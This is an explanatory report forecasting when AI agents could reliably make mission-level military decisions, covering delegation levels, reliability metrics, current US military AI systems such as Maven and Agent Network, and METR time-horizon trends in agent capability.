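# How soon will AI agents be reliable enough to make mission-level military decisions?

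## What exactly is being forecast?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases, software or sensors. Armed forces already use such agents to search intelligence, draft plans and propose targets, but people then decide what to do. Forecasts of when that might change depend heavily on what the forecaster means by "AI making military decisions", which could be a drone holding its aim on a moving truck or a computer sending a brigade to a new objective.

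*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that helps to distinguish these. An agent tracks the status of every unit in a theatre of operations and proposes new tasks for them as the situation changes. It proposes two moves. The first shifts a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second reassigns the unit that is screening the main attack, which means watching for the enemy and giving early warning, an hour before the attack begins. This would leave the attacking force without a screen when it is most exposed. The software represents both proposals in the same way, as a unit leaving one task and taking up another. A tester who sorted the agent's outputs by type would put both in the same class, and might well check only the maintenance move.

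The agent in this case moves a screening unit; it picks no target and fires nothing. Steering a weapon is a narrower job. A munition that keeps following a tank after its radio link fails is carrying out a choice an operator has already made. US policy on autonomy developed around weapons of this kind. Under the official definitions, as described in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and semi-autonomous if an operator must first pick the target or the specific group of targets. According to the article, it is unclear where planning agents would fall under these definitions. The directive that contains them, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace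 capabilities.

If the agent suggests the move to the commander, it has recommended a course of action, the military term for one candidate plan. If the order instead goes out and the unit drives off, the agent has made a mission-level decision, which is a choice that commits forces to an objective or changes how they pursue it. The text of the order may be identical in both cases. The maintenance move probably falls below this level, but it would reach it if the attack depended on those repairs, so the type of order alone does not determine whether a decision is mission-level.

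### Agents and commanders

Richard and colleagues break an agent into parts. A model, a large general-purpose AI system like those behind today's chatbots, interprets the situation and selects the next action. Tools connect the model to sensors, databases and other command systems. Memory holds the information the agent has gathered, sometimes for weeks and across changes of shift. A control loop, which they call the orchestrator, runs the model repeatedly, feeds each result back in, and can assign parts of the job to other copies of the agent.

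In the screening case, the loop might start by running the model on the commander's objective. The model outputs a request for the latest readiness reports, a tool fetches them, and they go into memory. On the next pass, the model identifies a gap elsewhere in the theatre, then a unit that appears free to fill it. Twenty passes later, the agent reassigns the unit. If one early report wrongly lists the screening unit as idle, every later pass builds on that mistake. A chatbot that answers a single question has far fewer chances to compound an error in this way.

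The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* defines command and control as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) describes it more simply as how the U.S. Department of Defense makes operational decisions. Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions, and control as the direction a commander gives to forces. Richard and colleagues distinguish the two by timing, with command setting the intent and starting conditions and control adjusting those conditions as events unfold.

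On that reading, moving the screening unit is an act of control, so a machine could make mission-level decisions without anyone appointing it commander. A general could keep full command and set the objective, but leave the hourly movement of units to an agent. Bad decisions about those movements could be enough to lose a battle. Richard and colleagues add that this can happen by default, because an agent that reorders priorities on its own initiative has acquired decision rights, whether or not anyone meant to grant them.

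### Who does what

A machine can do some of the steps between a sensor report and a unit's movement, but not others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four steps that researchers still use: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. The table applies these steps to the screening case.

| Step | In the screening case | Decision support | Supervised action | Full delegation |
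|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collect unit status, logistics and sensor reports | Agent and staff | Agent | Agent |
| Analyse | Find gaps and the units free to fill them | Agent and staff | Agent | Agent |
| Decide | Choose to move the screening unit | Commander | Agent chooses; a person approves or can veto | Agent |
| Act | Issue the order and follow it up | Staff | Agent | Agent |

In decision support, the system informs or recommends and a person decides. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, takes this approach at the level of a theatre of operations. Agents may correlate information and propose courses of action, always subject to the commander's approval. Product labels are a poor guide to how much a system does on its own. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for targeting,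 is called decision support, but it automatically sends fire orders to artillery units once a person approves a target (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

Supervised action covers two similar-sounding rules. Sheridan and Verplank's older scale of human-machine interaction, which PetroWiki reproduces in revised form, distinguishes a computer that acts "if human approves" from one that acts "unless human disapproves". If the responsible officer is busy for the whole hour before the attack, the screening unit stays where it is under the first rule but leaves under the second.

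*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, would require more of supervised action. Either a person must approve each step, or the step must be reversible, or a safeguard must limit the damage. The framework counts a change to stored computer code as reversible and a command to a running chemical process as irreversible. Forty minutes of a screening unit driving the wrong way can't be reversed either.

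Under full delegation, the agent analyses, decides and acts, and no person reviews or carries out the particular decision. People are still involved, but at an earlier stage. Zheng and colleagues distinguish an agent that receives a goal and fixed limits for each job from one that works under standing policies alone, and full delegation includes both. It can be limited to some of a force's tasks. For example, an army could fully delegate the reallocation of supply trucks and nothing else. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places a system that performs all tasks without oversight at the top of its scale, and one level lower a system that acts independently in certain circumstances and is under oversight in all others.

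The boundaries between these arrangements also shift in use. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the person's role moving from decision-maker to supervisor, and then to the earlier stages of design and authorisation, as systems gain autonomy and the time for reflection shrinks. Richard and colleagues argue that if officers approve almost every recommendation, the system has in effect taken over the decision. A forecast that counts only formal handovers of authority would miss such a change.

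### What "precise enough" could mean

Precision is too narrow a measure for forecasting when agents will be able to act alone. In gunnery, precision is how closely the rounds land together. In statistics, it is the share of a system's positive calls that are correct. If an agent marks 50 vehicles as missile launchers and 45 of them are, its precision is 90%. That figure leaves out the launchers it failed to mark. If there were 90 in the area, the agent missed half. High precision in spotting launchers is also weak evidence of how well an agent would decide whether to move a screening unit, since that decision is not really a positive call of this kind.

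Reliability fits the question better. It is the probability that a system performs a stated task acceptably under stated conditions. An agent that reallocates units acceptably in 190 of 200 varied exercises has an estimated reliability of 95% in exercises like those. The estimate no longer applies if jamming disrupts the agent's data links.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly, for several properties. They rightly measure these separately from average success, because an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain known tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. A commander can work around the first agent much more easily.

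Consistency, the extent to which repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, measures that difference. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and score the task as (2p − 1)², then average over tasks. Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time and get different scores. If one always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, it scores 1. If the other succeeds in four out of five runs of each task, it scores 0.36. A staff could keep the first agent away from its two bad tasks, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task. A high score doesn't show that an agent performs well, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

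Calibration is how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 recommendations that an agent marks as 80% certain, about 80 should prove correct; if only 60 do, the agent is overconfident. But an agent that marks every recommendation as 80% certain, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help an officer decide which ones to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether confidence is higher on the successes than on the failures. Under decision support, a person can act on that signal. Under full delegation, it helps only if the agent stops and refers the doubtful cases to someone, and those cases are then no longer fully delegated.

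### A question that events could settle

With these terms in hand, the forecast can take a form that evidence could prove right or wrong:

> By what year will an AI agent be able to reassign combat units during an operation, within a commander's stated intent and without a person reviewing each order? Trials run by someone other than its developer must show that, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, the agent makes serious errors no more often than an experienced staff with the same information and time.

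Each clause can move the answer by years. Changing the decision from combat units to maintenance units, for example, would bring the date forward, perhaps by a long way. The phrase "within a commander's stated intent" also leaves a lot unspecified, and two forecasters who fill in the details differently are forecasting different things. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) lists what a team has to settle before it delegates to an agent: what the agent may do, under what graded authority, with what oversight, and how control returns to people. The paper finds that current practice buries these choices in prompts and software settings.

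The error rate has to count only serious errors, because a rate that counted every error would treat a harmless slip the same as an unscreened attack. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of their overall score for this reason. If they included it, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look excellent.

The human staffs an agent would be compared with also make serious mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both by forces with large staffs and rigorous procedures. But an unaided staff may be the wrong comparison. An agent good enough to consider for full delegation is also good enough to advise, so the practical choice is between the agent alone and officers working with the agent. The agent could outperform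 an unaided staff well before it outperforms that combination. The officers might also add little except delay, and only a direct comparison would show whether they do.

The last clause, about evidence, is the hardest to satisfy. Richard and colleagues ask for an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument that links the two. A test score is evidence, but it supports a claim about the battlefield only if somebody can explain why behaviour in the test should carry over. Outcomes alone are not enough either, since an attack can succeed by luck without its screen. Richard and colleagues note that an agent that changes priorities because of new intelligence can produce exactly the same order as one that has misread the commander's intent. Whoever judges the trial therefore needs a record of the information the agent had and the steps it took.

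### Two dates

The question above is about technical readiness, meaning when an agent could do the job. Adoption happens separately, when an armed force fully delegates such decisions to an agent in real operations. Zheng and colleagues build their framework on this distinction. They rate an agent's capability separately from how much autonomy an organisation allows it, given the risk, how reversible its actions are and who will answer for the results. They compare this to employment, where a person may be able to do a task but still need approval first.

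The gap between what a weapon can do on its own and what people let it do can last a long time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, but only when operators switched that mode on. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril as able to run a whole mission by themselves, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each engagement. Admiral Brad Cooper stated a similar limit as policy in March 2026, writing that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

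Sources disagree on how firmly US rules require human involvement. Annett and Giordano read Directive 3000.09 as mandating it in every operational engagement of an AI-based system. Just Security reads the directive as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard with no agreed definition. What the military permits can also change quickly. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

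Practical obstacles can also hold back adoption. In the two military planning processes that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied, the main barrier to AI decision support was access to data, much of which was in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. Writing the software was a lesser problem. Poor access to data arguably delays both dates, because an agent that lacks data on which units are screening the attack is not ready to move them, even if it performs well in a laboratory with complete records.

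Adoption could also come before reliability. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, a system's capability limits how much autonomy an organisation may grant it, but this is a rule of good governance that a government at war can ignore. Richard and colleagues point out that the authority deciding whether to field a system weighs the test evidence against operational need, cost and schedule. That authority is usually outside the organisation that ran the tests. An army's choice to hand decisions to agents in 2030, or to keep refusing in 2040, would therefore not prove whether the agents are reliable.

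## What do military AI agents do today?

US military staff use AI agents mostly to write documents, sift intelligence and prepare strikes. No system that the Pentagon has publicly described has an agent that commits combat units to an objective on its own. Machines do act alone in some faster, narrower jobs, such as shooting down an incoming missile. Most of the public evidence is American, and some of it concerns systems that officials have announced but not yet put into service.

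### Office agents

The agents with the most users do paperwork. GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025, gives US service members, defence civilians and contractors access to commercial AI models. Since spring 2026 they have also been able to build their own agents there without writing code. *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), suggests using these agents to generate after-action reports, turn images into memos and analyse financial data.

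Officials give different counts of GenAI.mil users. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September, James Mazol, another official, said that 1.7 million had used the platform and about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026), so Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in. Within days of Mazol's statement, a senior official gave a still higher count (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026), so all these totals are rough.

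By mid-April, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and run 1.1 million sessions with them, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026). A session is one person using one agent once, so each agent was used about eleven times on average. Since a few popular agents account for thousands of sessions each, many of the others were probably tried once or twice and dropped.

These agents are a long way from making command decisions. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress in 5 hours instead of 200. He contrasted such work by "the average employee" with that of warfighters in Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the versions of ChatGPT and Grok added to the portal in August are cleared for sensitive but unclassified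 data. Mazol said the department plans to extend such models to its secret and top secret networks. Joint Base San Antonio notes that the portal reminds users to double-check everything it provides, and a user who does so can fix a bad memo before anyone acts on it.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, is much closer to combat. It combines satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace its spread from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which first tried it in 2020 with poor results. By 2022 a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The work needed far fewer people, but that doesn't show that the 20 chose better targets.

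Maven's largest test so far was Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, a Pentagon official said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. During the campaign, defence users used 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

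Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the human process that Maven speeds up. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets to available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to the units. Maven can propose targets, match munitions to them and assess the damage after a strike.

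Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did inside Maven. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and makes no direct targeting recommendations. A source familiar with it told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports. All three accounts could be true if Maven's older models produced the candidate targets and Claude helped staff search and sort them.

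Michael's account is harder to reconcile with these. In June he said that people still develop target lists "independent of AI", and that AI can help decide when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. He may have meant the lists that staff draw up before a war. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI business, was in use as well as Claude. The Pentagon credited Grok with helping to deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

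The sources agree more about where people step in. According to Defense One, Department policy requires a person to select every target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, says the user orders the strike once an aircraft or weapon has been assigned to it, then watches the effects through surveillance feeds. Maven supports the user's decisions up to that order, then carries out part of the action by automatically sending fire orders to artillery.

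It is less clear how much thought officers gave each target before approving it. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't establish that AI was "essentially running the show", as Tech Brew wrote it seemed to be. Fifty officers working in parallel would have had over an hour for each target, and staff could have reviewed many targets before the war began. But officers could equally have reached that rate by clicking through a list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says only that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target, and Defense One argues that targeting moved faster than checking, citing the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

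### Agent Network

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on June 25, 2026, most closely resembles the agent in the screening case. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The announcement says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

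An agent that scans continuously still changes the commander's position, because it also determines which developments reach the commander. In the process that Defense One describes, the staff start work when a commander asks for options. If a scanning agent missed the gap left by the screening unit, no option for closing that gap would appear, and the commander would have nothing to approve or reject.

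It is unclear how much of this is in service. The announcement promises testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that both were still under way. Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" that were due to hold first demonstrations by July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reported in August that the Department of War had missed that deadline and given no account of the projects' status. Agent Network's stated scope is wider than targeting. The department's list of projects describes it as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it).

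Other US plans for agents are at a similar stage. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole network protection team made up of agents (DefenseScoop, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). The Army is also prototyping a new command and control system, in which its leaders want AI to enable "human decisions at machine speed" (U.S. Army, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

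AI has made less progress in planning outside targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose AI tools for resupplying artillery with ammunition and for the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process for planning each day's sorties. Both tasks involve moving forces and supplies around a theatre, much like the agent's task in the screening case. In July 2026 neither tool existed, though parts may have been in development. Maven is moving towards this kind of planning. All the US combatant commands use it, and some of that use is now for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

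The number of agents is itself becoming a problem. A Pentagon intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

### Trust in the Air Force

The US Air Force wants its people to use AI much more. In the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink calls for moving from "deliberate experimentation" to "enterprise-wide operationalization", with AI in operators' hands across the service. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026) reports that training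 has begun, and describes experiments in which AI prepares the paperwork for promotions and awards while people still choose who gets them.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command and control programmes, suggests building trust by keeping each use narrow. Operators then have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can catch mistakes, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This is sensible for software that lists which aircraft can reach a target, because an experienced officer roughly knows the answer. It helps less with an agent that compares thousands of ways to rearrange a theatre's forces, because staff would want the agent for options they would never have found themselves, and those are the hardest to check by intuition.

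### Other countries

Less public information is available about systems elsewhere. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with decision support at the strategic and tactical levels. They say these systems all combine intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets. Tech Brew says one Israeli system suggests about 100 targets a day, but that figure doesn't show how many suggestions officers rejected.

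China's use is described as "experimentation", so it is unclear whether any unit relies on such a system in operations and at what point an officer intervenes. NATO bought a version of Maven for its own operational command in 2025, so allied headquarters have access to similar software, but the purchase is weak evidence of what staff let the software do.

### Drones, missiles and aircraft

Autonomy has advanced further in physical systems than in planning. Small attack drones in Ukraine usually carry a camera and a radio link, and jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres before the target. Some drones now carry software that can steer them after the link breaks. The operator marks a vehicle in the video, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. Nobody can correct the drone's course once the link is lost.

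Some weapons operated autonomously before modern AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that early Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated to a target by matching the ground below them to stored maps. Patriot and Aegis go further in automatic mode, where they also select which targets to engage.

Uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters are not yet in regular service in the United States. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025, and the Air Force aims to field such aircraft by the end of the decade. A nearby pilot would assign a task, such as searching the airspace ahead, and onboard software would fly the aircraft. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command for its drone efforts and aims for it to start operating in October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm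 up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Armed forces delegated these fast, narrow tasks first largely because people could not do them in time. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, and a drone operator whose link has failed can't steer at all. With the screening unit, by contrast, the attack is an hour away and a commander can spare five minutes to look at the proposal.

Narrow tasks are also easier to test. A developer can run tracking software against a thousand moving trucks and count how often it loses them, but no one can fight the same battle a thousand times with and without a screening unit. The possible damage from a mistake is also smaller. A drone that locks on to the wrong vehicle can kill the people in it, while a badly timed order to a screening unit can expose an entire attack.

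For these reasons, autonomy in weapons is a poor guide to when planning agents will get the same freedom. Air defences have had an automatic mode for about forty years, but commanders still decide where to move their brigades. However, planning could come under the same time pressure. If an enemy's agents cut its planning from hours to minutes, spending five minutes checking a proposal would be a bigger disadvantage than it is now.

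| Function | Degree of delegation | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft documents and analyse office data (GenAI.mil) | Decision support; the user checks the output | In service | DefenseScoop |
| Propose and rank targets, match munitions (Maven) | Decision support; a person selects the target | In service | Defense One |
| Send fire orders to artillery (Maven) | Supervised action; a person approves first | In service | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
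| Scan for developments and offer options (Agent Network) | Decision support; the commander decides | Launched, still in development | Department of War |
| Protect Army networks (team of agents) | Not public | Planned | DefenseScoop |
| Steer a drone to a target the operator chose | Full for steering, none for choosing the target | In service in Ukraine | Tech Brew |
| Engage incoming missiles and aircraft (Patriot, Aegis) | Full, once operators switch the mode on | In service since the 1980s | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |

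## How fast are AI agents improving?

The most widely used measure of progress in AI agents is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks they can complete. In 2023, the best agents had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about four minutes. By November 2026, the best agents had the same chance on tasks that take about a working week. None of these tasks is military, but the models come from the same companies that supply GenAI.mil and Maven, and many forecasts of future agents extrapolate from this trend.

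### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, introduced a measure called the time horizon in March 2025. It is the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR first pays software engineers, machine learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to do each task as fast as they can. One task, described by Understanding AI, involves writing custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions without breaking any existing function. It takes human programmers about eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes one expert two hours and another eight has a length of four hours.

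METR then gives an agent the same instructions. The agent attempts each task in six separate runs, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure.

The last step is to fit a curve to these results. If p is the agent's probability of completing a task that takes a human t minutes, the curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β).

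The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve and imply a β of about 0.56, so the odds of success fall by 43% with each doubling of task length. GPT-5 would complete about 36% of tasks that take a person four and a half hours, and 16% of those that take 18 hours. For work that must be done properly four times out of five, the 25-minute horizon is the relevant one. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

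### What the number does not mean

When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5 would get at least 0.67 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score for tasks of this length, but that is little help to a user whose tasks are always new.

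The human times also come from people who are new to the problem, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. They need longer than someone familiar with the project, which makes it hard to place a military decision on the scale. An officer who has followed an operation for a week might see in five minutes that the screening unit has to stay where it is, while a newcomer could need hours of reading to reach the same view. That the officer needs only five minutes doesn't mean an agent with a two-hour horizon could make the decision, because the officer relies on a week of context, while METR's tasks contain all the information needed.

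Time horizons also vary by field. METR's standard tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR later studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a one-week horizon in programming could therefore have a horizon of only an hour, or a few minutes, in planning a brigade's movements.

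### The trend since 2019

Understanding AI reports that GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that took programmers about two seconds, and that GPT-5 could complete tasks that took them around three hours, 5,400 times as long. This early trend amounts to a little over twelve doublings in six and a half years, or one about every six months. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months.

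In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the figures using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

These three doubling times lead to very different forecasts. Over a year, a horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, 7-fold at 131 days and 17-fold at 89 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which would grow to about 19, 37 or 92 hours in a year. The best models of autumn 2026 had horizons of about a working week, closest to the 37-hour forecast, though METR measured them on a different set of tasks.

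The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. Those up to Opus 4.5 come from the January revision.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
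| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Progress in 2026 surprised even people who follow it professionally. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is at the upper end of Cotra's original range.

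METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9. That figure comes from a new set of tasks, some far longer than any in the earlier sets. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that can finish tasks about a work week long.

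Horizons grow tenfold in a year at the central estimate, and about fivefold or fiftyfold at the two ends of the interval. A naive extrapolation by Kinniment and colleagues reaches 200 hours, or five working weeks, in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, which is eight months at the central pace, five at the fastest and eleven at the slowest. Even at the slowest pace, horizons would reach 200 hours before the end of 2027 if the trend continues.

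### Is progress itself speeding up?

These extrapolations assume a steady pace, but AI agents now do part of the research that produces better agents. If that work speeds up their development, the doubling time could keep getting shorter. METR published two analyses relevant to this possibility in November 2026.

The first is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its main conclusion, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence includes Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR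 Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (80% of a doubling, in proportional terms, is 2^0.8, or 1.74). That puts Anthropic five months ahead of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research.

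The evidence for the doubling is better than the evidence for its cause. EconoTimes notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of what AI had contributed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

Another plausible explanation is that Anthropic's models got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI's, but a year later. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's models didn't speed up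 until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Neither company has had a second speedup.

If Anthropic made a one-off gain, its progress should continue at the new rate in 2027, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the rate should rise again. One doubling at one company fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that doubling times will keep shrinking.

METR's second analysis looks at pretraining loss. Before training a model to act as an assistant, developers train it to predict the next word or fragment of huge amounts of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026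 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast.

There are good reasons to doubt that agents are improving seven times as fast, which would be a much bigger acceleration than the one at Anthropic. The pseudonymous writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once, around March 2026. If so, the steep part of the curve largely shows OpenAI catching up, and it will flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. gw offers this as the default explanation that other explanations should have to beat, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

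Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes agents useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan's article says that this stage brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Loss for Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than for OpenAI's.

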